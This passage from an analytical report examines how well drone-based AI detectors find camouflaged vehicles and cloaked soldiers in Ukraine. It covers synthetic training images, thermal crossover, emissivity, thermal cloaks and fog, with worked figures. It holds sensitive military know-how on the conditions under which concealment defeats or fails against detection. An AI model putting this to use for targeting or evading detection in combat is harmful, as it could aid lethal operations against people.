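The black bars hide parts of a vehicle but do not resemble real cover, so any gain from them must come from practice with incomplete vehicles. They raised the score by 5.8 points, compared with 13.1 for the edited pictures. On netting, the bars gained 8.1 points and the edited pictures 14.4, but on foliage the bars gained only 4.5 points and the edited pictures 20.1. The detector trained on uncovered vehicles evidently relied on seeing most of the vehicle, and training with the bars partly corrected this. For foliage, it also seems to have needed examples of vehicles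 among leaves. Training on edited pictures and bars together again gave a score of 69.9, so the edited pictures had probably already provided the practice with missing parts.

Training on pictures from the untuned model lowered the multispectral score from 75.4 to 70.9. Stein and colleagues think the editing model's training data included plenty of leaves and nets but hardly any multispectral camouflage, so the model drew something else on the vehicles. The detector then trained on cover that did not appear in the test. The drop is about the size of the variation between training runs, but images from a second editing model, Flux.2 Dev, lowered the score further, to 66.5.

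To correct this, the team tuned Qwen on 14 pairs of pictures, each showing a vehicle with and without its multispectral cover. No such pairs of photographs existed, so the researchers started with real photographs of covered vehicles and had Qwen remove the cover. When the tuned model's pictures made up half of the training mixture, the multispectral score reached 79.8, the highest in the experiment, but the score for all camouflaged vehicles fell to 64.9. The advantage of tuning is uncertain because putting black bars on half the pictures gave a score of 77.3, which varied widely between runs.

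Edited pictures could not replace real ones in training. A detector trained only on pictures edited with Qwen scored 54.9 on camouflaged vehicles, slightly worse than one trained without edited pictures, and one trained only on pictures edited with Flux scored 30.0. Stein and colleagues attribute this to the detector learning to rely on traces of editing that real photographs lack. About a tenth of the edited pictures had visible faults, such as an enlarged or missing barrel, but removing those pictures made no consistent difference.

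The experiment used only one detector, and the share of one quarter was the one that did best on the test photographs themselves, which makes the result look a little better than it should. The multispectral covers were apparently judged only by how they look in visible light, and results may differ in thermal images. The largest difference from Ukraine is the viewpoint. The software used to label the edited pictures ignored any box that filled less than 5% of the image, whereas a truck seen by a drone at 1 km fills a few hundredths of one percent. From above, the camera also sees mostly the top of the vehicle, where people put the cover, and little of the wheels, which may show beneath a net in a photograph taken from the ground.

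### From the height of a drone

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, tested detectors on targets of about the right size. The team, mostly from Fuzhou University in China, mounted three special cameras on a drone. The first records 25 narrow bands of red and near-infrared light, in which paint or netting may differ from leaves of the same green. The second records the polarization of visible light (the direction in which its waves vibrate), which smooth and rough surfaces alter differently. The third is a thermal camera. The drone also carried an ordinary camera for reference only.

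The collection holds 3,726 sets of simultaneous pictures from woodland, grassland, mixed vegetation, suburbs and towns. The targets fill only 0.014% to 0.031% of the polarization picture, equivalent to squares 26 to 39 pixels wide. Judging by the camera data, the squares would be about 9 to 13 pixels wide in the coarser thermal picture, not far from the 8-pixel truck in the earlier example.

With one camera, the detectors found 52% of the targets in thermal images, 59% in spectral images and 62% in polarization images, with precision between 87% and 92%. The detectors were small YOLO models, and they missed this many targets even though they had trained on the same five kinds. The confidence threshold was only 0.1, and a higher one would have missed more targets. Combining the three cameras raised recall to 70%. Vegetation also caused false alarms. The spectral detector reported a missile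 vehicle in mixed vegetation and a tank in woodland, but neither was there.

It is unclear how much of the loss comes from camouflage, because the collection contains no uncovered vehicles for comparison and targets this small are hard to detect anyway. Two of the five classes, "plastic tank" and "plastic missile vehicle", are presumably dummies, which the recall figures include. Wang and colleagues trained on four-fifths of the pictures and tested on the rest. If they split the pictures at random, nearly identical ones from the same flight could have ended up in both sets and raised every score. Recall on unfamiliar ground would then be lower than 52% to 62%.

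Other evidence from the air is more limited. The STORE scores of Liezenga and colleagues combine hidden and visible vehicles. *Multimodal Object Detection Under Sparse Forest-Canopy Occlusion* (2026) calls detection under even a thin forest canopy "a difficult open problem" and offers a proof of concept. Its method includes synthetic-aperture imaging, which combines pictures from many positions so that objects on the ground line up and stay sharp while the leaves above them blur. Its detector scored 0.83 mAP on three classes of thermal images, but those came from a general test set by the camera maker Teledyne FLIR, so the score doesn't measure how well it detects vehicles under trees.

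A separate research field, camouflaged object detection, develops models that trace the outline of an object that blends into its background. Xiao and colleagues compared 48 of these models. Most of the test material shows animals. According to *CAMotion* (2026), the smallest standard collection consists of 76 pictures found by searching Google for "camouflaged animal", and a much larger one covers humans and more than 90 animal species. A moth on bark is hard to detect mainly because of low contrast, since its whole outline faces the camera, so good results on moths are weaker evidence that a model can find a truck whose outline is under a net. Empty ground is also scarcer in these collections than in reconnaissance video. Only 3,000 of the 10,000 pictures in COD10K, the best-known collection, are background pictures.

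Ukrainian researchers have worked more with ordinary detectors. *AUTOMATIC DETECTION OF HIDDEN OBJECTS USING UAVS* (2025) reviews neural networks for finding camouflaged objects from drones, concentrating on the YOLO family and its modified versions.

### Claims about seeing through nets

Claims that AI finds hidden Russian equipment date back to the first year of the full-scale war. Mezha Media's *Ukrainian developers use artificial intelligence for more accurate drones bombardment* (2022) repeated a Polish reporter's account of developers who used AI to help drone crews find and bomb well-camouflaged vehicles.

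Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones get smarter with AI system* (2024) reports ZIR System's claim that its module can detect equipment hidden in forests. The company gave a recognition range of 150 to 800 m, depending on target type, and up to 1,000 m for automatic targeting. It gave no range for hidden equipment and no detection rate.

Another company's program, Clarity, searches still photographs instead of video. *AI capable of detecting camouflaged Russian positions developed in Ukraine* (Miroshnychenko, 2025) quotes a company representative as saying that reconnaissance aircraft return with 1,500 to 2,000 high-quality images, which analysts take up to six hours to check and the software 20 to 30 minutes. At the upper limits, an analyst spends about 11 seconds on each image, so software could plausibly detect covered vehicles that people miss. Clarity's makers say it can spot camouflaged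 objects, but they leave the final report to a person to avoid errors and omissions.

The company behind Clarity trained it on 100,000 images from open sources, mainly YouTube, and CSIS reports that ZIR also trained its model on open-source data. Videos of hidden vehicles usually reach YouTube because a drone crew found the vehicle. Vehicles that nobody found are missing from the training data, so a model could do well on published examples of camouflage and still miss the best-hidden vehicles.

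In May 2026 an article on VPK.name, a Russian defence news site, also claimed that modern neural networks can recognise equipment under nets or partly hidden in bushes. It offered no data and relied largely on a report by the British military broadcaster Forces News. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026), a UNITED24 Media summary of the same report, does not mention nets or bushes.

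The Russian article also describes guidance like that of the Lupynis, in which the operator chooses a patch of the picture and software follows it. This would work on a net as well as on a bare tank, so a video of a drone flying into a netted vehicle is weak evidence that software recognised the vehicle. The Institute for the Study of War wrote in June 2025 that drones with machine vision could follow a target but could not distinguish targets on their own.

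### A net with nothing under it

If a net hides a truck so completely that the picture would look the same without it, a detector must give both scenes the same score, however well it was trained. That score depends on how often such nets covered trucks in the training images. If labellers marked every netted mound as a vehicle, perhaps because later footage showed one driving out, the detector will report empty nets as vehicles. If they marked only vehicles they could recognise, it will miss many nets with vehicles under them.

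In a hypothetical set of 100 nets, 30 cover a vehicle. A detector that reports a vehicle under every net has 100% recall and 30% precision. One that reports a vehicle only when a barrel or wheel is visible might report 13, 12 of them correctly, for 40% recall and 92% precision. A claim that software "sees through nets" could refer to either detector.

The TNO experiment can't show whether its detector learned to recognize covered vehicles or only the covers. All the camouflaged test photographs contain a vehicle, and the researchers made their training pictures by adding covers to vehicles. Leaves or netting in the middle of a training picture therefore always appeared with a vehicle, so the detector could have learned to treat the net itself as a sign of one. That would raise its score in this test and cause false alarms over empty nets in the field. Checking for this would require photographs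 of nets with nothing beneath them, which the study does not describe.

A detector can have a separate class for covered positions. It can then correctly report "net" even when nobody knows what is underneath, and a person or another sensor can check what is there. Thermal imagery or a second flight on another day may help, but neither is conclusive, because an army can also leave empty positions out as bait.

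### Tracks and movement

A tracked vehicle leaves two dark lines when it crosses a wet field. If they end at a tree line, an analyst will suspect a vehicle there even if the picture shows only trees, but a detector trained to find only vehicles will report nothing. A detector can also be trained to find tracks, and Clarity's makers claim that their program notes traces that suggest an enemy presence. However, tracks show only that a vehicle passed, perhaps a week ago, and it may have driven out again on the other side of the trees.

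Under standard scoring, a box drawn around tracks 50 m from a hidden truck is an error even when it leads the analyst to the right place, because it does not overlap the truck. The 70% figure for Avengers refers to equipment, so such reports probably do not count towards it.

A person watching the video can quickly spot a moving vehicle covered in branches, because it looks like a bush moving along a road. A detector that processes each frame separately cannot use this movement, because each frame shows only a bush. The usual kind of tracker does not help, because it links the detector's boxes across frames and has nothing to link if the detector never boxes the vehicle.

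Software can also look for movement directly by aligning two frames and checking what has changed, but this is difficult from a drone. A truck at 30 km/h covers about 1.7 m between frames at the five frames a second that Kostiv and colleagues give for server systems. In the picture 640 pixels wide, at 1 km, that is about 2 pixels, while a swinging camera may shift the whole scene by 40. An alignment error of 2 pixels would hide the truck's movement. Comparing frames a full second apart makes the task easier, because the truck has then moved more than 9 pixels, which is more than its own length. But the drone also moves during that second, which makes tall trees appear to move against the ground.

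Motion-based software detects only that something is moving. It could be a military truck under branches, a farmer's tractor or a cow, and the cover hides the features that would tell them apart. Research on finding hidden objects in video is also less developed than research on still images. Of the 48 models that Xiao and colleagues compared, only eight use video.

Video can still help with a vehicle that hides while the drone is watching. If a tracker follows an uncovered truck to the edge of a wood and no truck comes out, the system can mark the spot, even though no detector could find the truck in the current frame. The mark becomes unreliable once the drone turns away, because the truck may then leave unseen.

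## Night, thermal cameras and thermal masking

At night, an uncovered truck in an open field can be as hard for a daylight camera to pick up as a truck under a good camouflage net by day. Drone crews can switch to a thermal camera, which works in total darkness but usually has fewer pixels than a daylight camera and needs thermal contrast between the truck and the ground.

### Daylight cameras in the dark

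Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that reaches a pixel varies at random by about the square root of the average. If grass reflects 10,000 photons onto a pixel in daylight, the count varies by about 100, or 1%. A truck that reflects 40% less light sends 6,000, so the two are easy to tell apart. In light a thousand times weaker, the grass sends 10 photons and the truck 6, and the grass count varies by about 3, nearly as much as the difference between them. Full moonlight is several hundred thousand times weaker than sunlight.

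The camera can amplify the signal, but that also amplifies the noise. It can collect light for longer, but then movement blurs the picture. If a camera with a 32-degree view and 1,920 pixels across swings by 10 degrees a second, the scene shifts by 600 pixels a second. At that speed, an exposure of a thousandth of a second blurs the picture by less than one pixel, while a thirtieth of a second blurs it by 20, almost the length of the truck at 1 km. A stabilised mount removes much of the blur caused by the camera's movement, but not the blur caused by a moving truck.

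Colour degrades early as light fades, because each pixel of an ordinary colour camera sits behind a red, green or blue filter that blocks most of the light. Software that reduces image noise may also erase a truck only a few pixels long.

A detector can recover some of the loss because its later layers combine many pixels. A truck seen from the side at 1 km covers about 180 pixels, and averaging over them cuts the random variation about 13-fold. But the network has to learn to do this from noisy night images. A network trained on clean daylight photographs responds to small steps in tone as if they were edges, and a noisy image is full of such steps.

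In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) at TNO, the Dutch institute behind the camouflage experiment, used matching software to align colour and thermal pictures of the same scenes. The software failed most often on colour pictures taken in low light because it couldn't find enough points in them to match, which gives some idea of how much detail darkness removes.

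### Temperature and emissivity

Every object gives off infrared radiation, and gives off more as it gets warmer. Thermal cameras on small drones mostly detect long-wave infrared, at wavelengths of roughly 7 to 14 micrometres, where emitted heat outweighs reflected sunlight even by day.

The radiation also depends on the surface. Emissivity is the radiation that a surface gives off as a share of what a perfect emitter would give off at the same temperature. Soil, leaves, skin and most paints have an emissivity above 0.9, and polished metal can be below 0.1. An opaque surface with low emissivity reflects more of the radiation from its surroundings, which outdoors often means a cold sky. If ε is the emissivity, T the temperature of the surface and S that of its surroundings, both in kelvin, the radiation leaving the surface is roughly proportional to

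ε × T⁴ + (1 − ε) × S⁴

If two plates are at 20 °C under a clear sky that radiates like a surface at −40 °C, the plate with an emissivity of 0.95 has an apparent temperature of about 18 °C and the plate with an emissivity of 0.5 about −5 °C, a difference of 23 degrees. The formula is simplified, because it adds up all wavelengths and a camera records only some, but it shows how a cover can make its wearer look colder than the ground.

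### The daily cycle

A parked truck's thin sheet metal heats up quickly in the sun and cools quickly after sunset, while the ground stores more heat and changes temperature more slowly. The truck might be 15 degrees warmer than the grass in the early afternoon and a few degrees colder at three in the morning. Its temperature therefore crosses the ground's twice a day, usually after sunrise and again around sunset. Around these times, known as thermal crossover, the truck can almost vanish from the thermal image even in clear air.

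Parts of the background also reverse in relative brightness. *Caltech Aerial RGB-Thermal Dataset in the Wild* (2024) plots the relative brightness of each kind of surface in its drone pictures over the day. Water and bare ground swap places, and two thermal pictures of the same spot in Duck, North Carolina, taken at different hours, show the reversal. *ThermalDiffusion* (2025), which turns daylight pictures into artificial thermal ones, describes water as cooler than land by day and warmer after sunset, and thermal pictures as having more contrast by day. A detector trained on afternoon thermal pictures will therefore encounter rather different backgrounds at night.

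The best measurement of how crossover affects a detector comes from a study of drones as targets. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026) of the German Aerospace Center trained YOLO models on thermal footage and tested them on 60 separate sequences whose labels mark the frames with crossover. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, their reference model missed 37.7% of the drones without crossover and 65.3% of those with it. Crossover affected more than half of the labelled drones in the collection. The researchers could not fully separate its effect from that of the target and its surroundings, so part of the increase may come from smaller drones or busier backgrounds. A small drone against the sky or a building also heats and cools differently from a truck on grass, so the figures cannot be assumed to apply to vehicles.

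Crossover happens at different hours for different targets, and a recently driven truck may not go through it at all, because its engine, exhaust and tyres stay warmer than the ground for a while. People are usually easiest to pick out when the ground is coldest. *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018) reports a small trial with volunteers playing poachers, in which morning flights found 77%, 81% and 100% of the people, while evening results varied widely. Sun-warmed ground stayed warm for hours and caused false alarms. Vegetation hid some of the people even in the morning, and the paper acknowledges that there were too few flights for firm conclusions.

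Cloud weakens the daily temperature cycle. *Optimising observing strategies for monitoring animals using drone-mounted thermal infrared cameras* (2018) notes that the ground still warms on an overcast day, but that the hours with enough contrast to detect an animal may last longer. A cold, parked truck, unlike an animal, produces no heat, so under cloud its contrast may stay weak from morning to evening.

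### One warm patch in a large pixel

Even a hot object can produce a weak signal if it is much smaller than the area one pixel covers. In a thermal camera with a 32-degree view and 640 pixels across, each pixel covers about 0.9 m at 1 km. A truck might have a patch 0.3 m square over its engine that is 40 degrees warmer than its surroundings. If the patch falls inside one pixel, it fills (0.3 / 0.9)², or one ninth, of the pixel's area. The camera averages over that area, so the pixel reads about 40 / 9 = 4.4 degrees warmer than its neighbours.

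At 2 km the same patch fills one thirty-sixth of a pixel and adds 1.1 degrees. With the wider lens of the ordinary Mavic 3T at 1 km, it adds about 1.7. If the patch sits where four pixels meet, each gets only a quarter of the effect, and lens blur spreads it further.

Natural variation in ground temperature usually matters more here than sensor noise, which is rarely the obstacle. Dry soil, wet soil, stones, puddles and tree shadows can differ by several degrees within a few metres. The uncooled cameras on small drones typically have noise of about 0.05 degrees, so a rise of 4.4 degrees is nearly 90 times as large, and even 1.1 degrees is more than 20 times as large.

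A thermal picture of 640 by 512 has 327,680 pixels. If the ground temperature follows the bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 degree, about two pixels will be 4.4 degrees or more above average by chance. If the standard deviation is 2 degrees, there will be about 4,500. These estimates are rough because real ground does not follow the bell curve and its warm pixels come in clumps, but the truck's warm pixel stands out on an even field before dawn and is hard to pick out on a patchy one after a sunny day.

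In tests by Lenhard and colleagues, detection also depended on the background. Their reference model missed 12% of drones in sequences over water, 22% against the sky and 68% in urban scenes. It also missed 71% of drones covering less than 8 by 8 pixels, compared with 34% of those covering between 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 pixels.

It is also hard to identify an object from a single warm pixel, which could be an engine cover, a stove, a dog or a decoy heater. *EfficientIR-Det Towards Efficient and Accurate DETR for UAV Infrared Object Detection* lists the lack of colour and texture among the main difficulties of thermal images from drones, along with tiny targets, heat clutter and noise. A detector can use the other seven pixels of the truck's length only if the cold bodywork differs from the grass in the thermal image.

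The camera's processing can then remove part of the temperature difference. Thermal sensors typically deliver 12 to 16 bits per pixel, while the video has 8, or 256 levels of brightness. If a scene runs from 10 to 30 °C and the camera spreads that range evenly over the levels, a truck pixel 4.4 degrees warmer than its neighbours is 56 levels brighter. If a fire at 210 °C comes into view, that difference shrinks to fewer than 6 levels. Most cameras use more sophisticated methods that reduce this effect, but they still adjust the contrast automatically from frame to frame. In one sequence that Lenhard and colleagues examined, the detector lost a drone just as the contrast jumped and didn't find it again in the following frames, although the drone was still visible.

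### Daylight training and thermal pictures

In a daylight picture, a truck's features come from its paint, windows, markings and shadows. In a thermal picture, paint and markings mostly disappear, and brightness depends on temperature and emissivity. The engine may be the brightest part, and the windscreen may be the darkest because it reflects the sky. A truck that looks darker than the grass in daylight may look brighter than it in a thermal picture. Some cameras also let the operator choose whether hot objects appear white or black. The truck's outline remains visible, so a model trained on daylight pictures can still use it, but the combinations of parts that its later layers learned no longer match.

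Testing a detector properly on thermal imagery requires pictures recorded by a thermal camera, and not every study that reports thermal results uses them. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) tested a small YOLO11 model on simulated thermal and night-vision versions of a military dataset with 1,700 drone images and classes such as tank, artillery and soldier. To make the thermal version, the researchers turned ordinary pictures grey, stretched the contrast and replaced each shade of grey with a colour on a scale from dark to bright yellow. For the night-vision version, they brightened the grey pictures and tinted them green. A white car therefore looks hot in the thermal version and a dark tank looks cold, even if the tank has stood in the sun all day with its engine running.

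The team trained and tested a separate model on each version. AP50 was 68.0 for the simulated thermal pictures, 70.1 for the simulated night pictures and 60.3 for the plain grey ones. The thermal version contains essentially the same information as the grey one, because each grey level was simply given a colour, so heat can't explain its lead of nearly 8 points. The lead probably comes from the contrast stretching or from chance differences between training runs. The grey model had the highest recall of all. The scores show that a detector can learn to work with recoloured daylight photographs, but they aren't evidence about night or thermal cameras, so they don't support the paper's conclusion that night vision is the best choice for accuracy.

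Barisic Kulas, Jurasovic and Bogdan (2025), in *Unlocking Thermal Aerial Imaging*, added computer-generated drones as an extra class to real thermal pictures from HIT-UAV, which a drone recorded over streets, parks and car parks by day and night from heights of 60 to 130 m. On the added drones, a detector trained on daylight images scored 42.9, and one trained on thermal images scored 99.5. Part of this gap arose because the team generated the drones in the training and test pictures in the same way, which made the task unusually easy for the thermal detector.

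The results for the real objects in HIT-UAV better show what a detector with the right training can do. A small YOLOv8 model reached an AP50 of 96.5 for cars and 92.3 for people, and it found 94% of the cars and 88% of the people. Its AP50 was 69.9 for "other vehicles", which had only 68 examples in the test. These scores are close to the best case for thermal detection, because the cars and people were uncovered and about 100 m away, compared with 1 km in the examples above, and the training images came from the same collection.

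Eker and colleagues trained the detector RF-DETR on three collections of thermal drone pictures, then also tested it on two collections it had not trained on. Most of the training pictures came from DroneVehicle, a large set of traffic scenes, and another of the three collections, M3OT, was filmed with a Mavic 3T. By the strict rule, RF-DETR scored 63.3 on test pictures from the three training collections, 50.8 on Kust4K, which has similar views, and 25.6 on VTUAV. A drone filmed VTUAV from only 5 to 20 m up, so the vehicles look much larger.

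These drops involved only thermal pictures, so differences among thermal pictures are enough to halve a score. The team then added training pictures from each of the two new collections, in several forms, and retrained the detector.

| Added training pictures from the new collection | Score on Kust4K | Score on VTUAV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Daylight pictures in colour | 57.1 | 30.1 |
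| The same pictures in grey | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| The same pictures turned into artificial thermal ones | 60.0 | 37.3 |
| Grey and artificial thermal pictures together | 62.4 | 40.2 |
| Real thermal pictures | 67.5 | 52.3 |

The grey pictures contain no thermal information, yet they provide half the improvement that real thermal pictures would on Kust4K and nearly a third on VTUAV. Eker and colleagues infer that much of the difference between the collections lay in vehicle size, viewing angle and surroundings. The artificial thermal pictures, which a generative model produced from daylight ones, helped most where the new collection was least like the old, but a large gap remained. The researchers explain that a daylight picture doesn't reveal whether an engine is running or how long a car has stood in the sun, so the model can only repeat heat patterns from its training.

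A thermal detector may also fail on footage from a different thermal camera. Lenhard and colleagues had footage of the same flights from two thermal cameras, made by FLIR and InfraTec. On the FLIR footage, a detector trained on InfraTec footage scored 61.4, against 62.5 for one trained on FLIR. On the InfraTec footage, the FLIR-trained detector scored only 45.9, against 69.0 for the one trained on InfraTec. A model trained on grey thermal video missed 99.9% of the drones in a false-colour collection, though that collection also differed in other ways because it was filmed from a flying drone. Ukrainian units fly many kinds of drones, so a model trained on one camera may need new training images for the next.

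### Cloaks and blankets in Ukraine

Thermal masking uses covers or materials to reduce the thermal contrast of what lies beneath them. A cover can slow the flow of heat to its outer surface, have a low emissivity, or both. A resting person gives off about 100 watts and a walking person several times that, and this heat still escapes through openings, through the fabric or, after a while, from a cloak that has itself become warm.

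Both armies use thermal covers. Cooperativa's *Capas antidrones ayudan a hacer "invisibles" a los soldados ucranianos* (2026), which the Chilean broadcaster took from the Spanish agency EFE, describes Ukrainian volunteers led by the teacher Natalia Tjorzevska who now mainly sew capes against Russian thermal drones. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian troops have a new way of hiding from night drones* (2025) covers a thermal blanket that the Ukrainian company STG Defense developed because the best Western ones cost up to $2,000. Zakharova (2026), writing for the Russian state outlet Vesti, reports that a company in Voronezh says it has delivered more than 1,000 sets of its "Viperhood" cape to Russian troops. The sellers and volunteers say that the covers work, but none of these sources gives a test result.

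Ukrainian accounts of Russian anti-thermal covers are mostly scornful. In *In these cloaks, you can bury russians immediately* (2026), published by ArmyInform, the news agency of Ukraine's defence ministry, Captain Rostyslav Yashchyshyn of the 63rd Brigade says that the wearers are clearly visible, though the Russians are convinced the cloaks work. In ArmyInform's *It would be strange not to hit* (2025), a sergeant near Pokrovsk calls most of the cloaks poor and says his unit's reconnaissance still detects the soldiers under them. He says his unit also finds Russian groups by their tracks, which the cloaks don't hide. Kyiv Post describes a thermal video from the 63rd Brigade in which drones drop munitions on cloaked soldiers, but could not verify when or where the brigade filmed it. Militarnyi's *Deceptive defense* reports that small Russian groups in anti-thermal ponchos advanced on the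 60th Brigade across open ground and suffered losses from drones.

These videos come from the side that won the encounter, so, like the Lancet footage, they show that cloaks sometimes fail but not how often.

A Ukrainian officer who says the cloaks partly work is more convincing, since he has no reason to advertise Russian equipment. In *Антитепловізійні плащі й тумани* (Morymukh, 2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site ForUA, a National Guard battalion commander with the call sign Vais says that Russian soldiers near Dobropillia cross open ground alone or in pairs without being noticed on thermal cameras. As a soldier walks, the cloak heats up until drones can see it, and he has to hide while it cools. An advance may therefore take several days, or even a week, but some of the infantry get through.

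Euromaidan Press' *A Russian soldier dressed as a penguin* describes a similar mixed result. A drone killed a Russian in a thermal poncho on a snowy field, although he was barely visible in a brief shot from an attacking drone's thermal camera. The Ukrainians may have spotted him with a daylight camera, since a thermal poncho offers no particular protection against those.

### How covers fail

Anti-thermal cloaks can fail because heat builds up or because they leave gaps. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s anti-drone cloaks are useless*, which relays reporting by the British newspaper The Telegraph, says that Russian soldiers often left their heads, arms or legs exposed. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, attributed this to soldiers not understanding their equipment.

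An exposed head is much easier to detect with a thermal camera at close range. At 1 km, where each pixel is 0.9 m across on the ground, a head that covers 0.05 square metres and is 25 degrees warmer than the ground raises the pixel's reading by only about 1.5 degrees. At 200 m, each pixel is 18 cm across, so the head fills more than one and shows the full 25-degree difference. A drone that flies in to check a faint warm spot will soon get a clear image of it, so an uncovered head that hardly matters during the search can expose a person once the drone approaches.

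The same article reports that faulty covers show up as cold spots against warmer ground. Hamish de Bretton-Gordon, a former British Army colonel, told The Telegraph that this contrast made the wearers easier to find. A cover with low emissivity would look colder than the ground under a clear sky, as in the example of the two plates. A well-insulated cover that has cooled faster than the soil would also look colder.

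Such a patch can also appear because the background has changed. According to *Controlling thermal emission with metasurfaces and its applications* (2024), a review of materials with engineered surfaces, traditional thermal camouflage works only at specific background temperatures. A soldier whose camouflage matches shaded grass will no longer match the background when he walks onto sun-warmed asphalt. Researchers have built surfaces that adjust their emission electrically. One graphene device changed how a hand looked to a thermal camera when they applied 3 volts, but this was a laboratory demonstration on an area the size of a hand.

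### Who was watching the screen

All the Ukrainian accounts above rest on what people saw or said they saw. None includes a detector's score for a cloaked soldier, or even indicates whether a detector was running. This matters because people and detectors use thermal images differently.

*Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) gives an example of people using context to interpret a thermal feed. In January 2025, Maurin was in a command post at Pokrovsk and made a fake radio call, as if from a trench, when it was unclear which side held it. Two minutes later, he and his colleagues watched on a drone's thermal feed as two white figures and an unarmed third came out of a bunker. They concluded that Russians held the trench and probably had a prisoner. A detector would at best have reported three people. Maurin, whose company develops decoys, says that the effect of deception on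 automated classifiers is his own proposal and that he has not observed it.

A cloaked soldier could be harder for a detector to spot than for a human observer. A detector trained mostly on bright people against dark ground may give a dark patch a low score, even when the patch's movement would catch a person's eye. In its video caption, the 63rd Brigade jokes about turtles and zombies, which suggests that a cloaked soldier doesn't look much like a person. The shape would therefore also be unfamiliar to a model trained on ordinary infantry.

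Training can remove part of this disadvantage. Eker and colleagues inverted the brightness of some training images at random, so that cold objects on warm ground appeared as often as the reverse. A detector trained this way would not depend on people being brighter than the background. It would still need examples of the cloaked shape, and Ukraine has plenty of footage that could supply them. There is no public information on whether Avengers' models were trained on such footage or on their recall for cloaked soldiers.

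For vehicles, the closest measurement comes from Wang and colleagues, whose thermal detector missed nearly half of the camouflaged targets. There were no uncovered vehicles for comparison, so the share of misses due to masking is unknown. The researchers describe insulation, coatings and nets that reduce or break up a vehicle's heat pattern, and argue that no cover can remove its heat, reflected light and polarization signal at the same time.

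## Fog, rain, snow and smoke

Enough fog, rain, snow or smoke can hide even an uncovered truck in daylight from a drone's camera. Droplets and particles scatter some of the light from the truck before it reaches the camera. They also scatter daylight from other directions into the lens, which washes out the picture.

### The haze model

Most studies of detectors in haze describe both effects with one formula, which gives the brightness of each pixel:

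I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = e^(−b × d)

I is the brightness that the camera records, and J is the brightness it would record in perfectly clear air. A is the airlight, the brightness of the haze itself. The transmission t is the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera. The distance from the camera to the object is d, and the scattering coefficient b is how strongly the air scatters light per kilometre.

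A truck and the grass beside it are equally far from the camera, so they get the same amount of airlight, and the contrast between them is t times what it would be in clear air. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains, so b is about 3.9 divided by the visibility in kilometres. Meteorologists call it fog when visibility is below 1 km. At exactly 1 km, b is 3.9 per km, and the truck keeps 14% of its contrast at 500 m.

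| Distance to target | Visibility 1 km | Visibility 4 km | Visibility 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 31% | 75% | 89% |
| 500 m | 14% | 61% | 82% |
| 1 km | 2% | 38% | 68% |
| 2 km | 0.04% | 14% | 46% |

CSIS published recognition ranges of 1 km on average and 2 km at best. These ranges cannot hold in uniform fog with a visibility of 1 km, though the 300 m range of earlier systems might still be possible. The 1 km range is an average for combat, and CSIS doesn't mention the weather.

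Take the earlier example of a truck with a tone of 90 on grass at 150. If the fog has a brightness of 200, then at 500 m the truck has a tone of about 185 in the video and the grass about 193, so the difference between them shrinks from 60 to about 8. At 1 km it is just over 1, the smallest step that 8-bit video can record.

Fog shrinks the natural variation in the grass by the same factor, so it does not blend a truck into the grass as a net does. Software could in principle multiply the differences back up, but it would also multiply the camera's random noise, which does not shrink because the bright fog sends plenty of photons. With the earlier figure of 1% noise, a pixel at 200 varies by about 2, so the truck's difference from the grass is four times the noise at 500 m and smaller than the noise at 1 km. Averaging over many pixels could still help a detector, but video compression tends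 to discard such faint differences before the picture reaches a server.

Real fog is rarely even and often lies in a shallow layer, so it reduces contrast only along the part of the line of sight inside that layer. If a drone flies at 200 m and looks at a truck 1 km away through a layer 50 m thick, a quarter of the path is in fog. With the same b, 38% of the contrast survives instead of 2%. The ground-level visibility that a weather station reports is therefore an uncertain guide to what a drone can see.

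### Thermal cameras in haze and fog

Particles scatter radiation strongly if they are about as large as its wavelength or larger. Haze particles are mostly smaller than a micrometre, far below the 7 to 14 micrometre wavelengths that long-wave thermal cameras detect, so these cameras see through haze far better than daylight cameras. Fog droplets are often 10 micrometres across or more, large enough to scatter long-wave infrared too. In light fog with small droplets, a thermal camera may still see several times as far as a daylight camera, but in dense fog the advantage can almost disappear.

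The same formula works for thermal pictures with a different b. In the earlier example, a warm engine patch made one pixel 4.4 degrees warmer than its neighbours at 1 km. If the fog scatters thermal radiation a third as strongly as visible light, 27% of that difference remains, or about 1.2 degrees, which the camera records easily. If it scatters both equally, 0.09 degrees remains, not much more than the camera's noise of 0.05 degrees. Thermal cameras can therefore see through fog one morning and not the next at the same place. CSIS counts infrared cameras among the sensors that fog, rain and snow weaken.

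Weather also changes the temperatures in the scene, even when the air is clear. According to *Who Cares about the Weather?* (2023), a preprint on detection in thermal images, thermal systems are especially likely to lose accuracy over time because the heat patterns of objects and their surroundings vary so much with the environment.

### Rain and snow

Raindrops are about a millimetre across, so they scatter visible and thermal radiation about equally, but there are far fewer of them than droplets in fog. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), a survey on self-driving cars, notes that most rain and snowfall would not bring visibility on a road below 1 km, and that the worst loss of visibility comes from the water film and mist. A drone avoids tyre spray but can still get water on its lens.

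Drops near the camera also leave streaks. A drop falling at 7 m/s moves 7 cm during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. Five metres in front of a full-HD camera with a 32-degree view, that makes a streak about 47 pixels long, twice the length of the truck at 1 km. The streak is faint, out of focus and gone in the next frame, so a tracker can discard a false alarm that it causes. A drop on the lens stays in place and smears the same part of the picture for many frames. A drop on a thermal camera's lens is worse, because water blocks long-wave infrared and the camera records the temperature of the drop.

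Rain cools a truck and the soil and leaves around it to similar temperatures, which reduces thermal contrast unless the engine is running. Wet ground is also darker in daylight, so a dark vehicle may stand out less.

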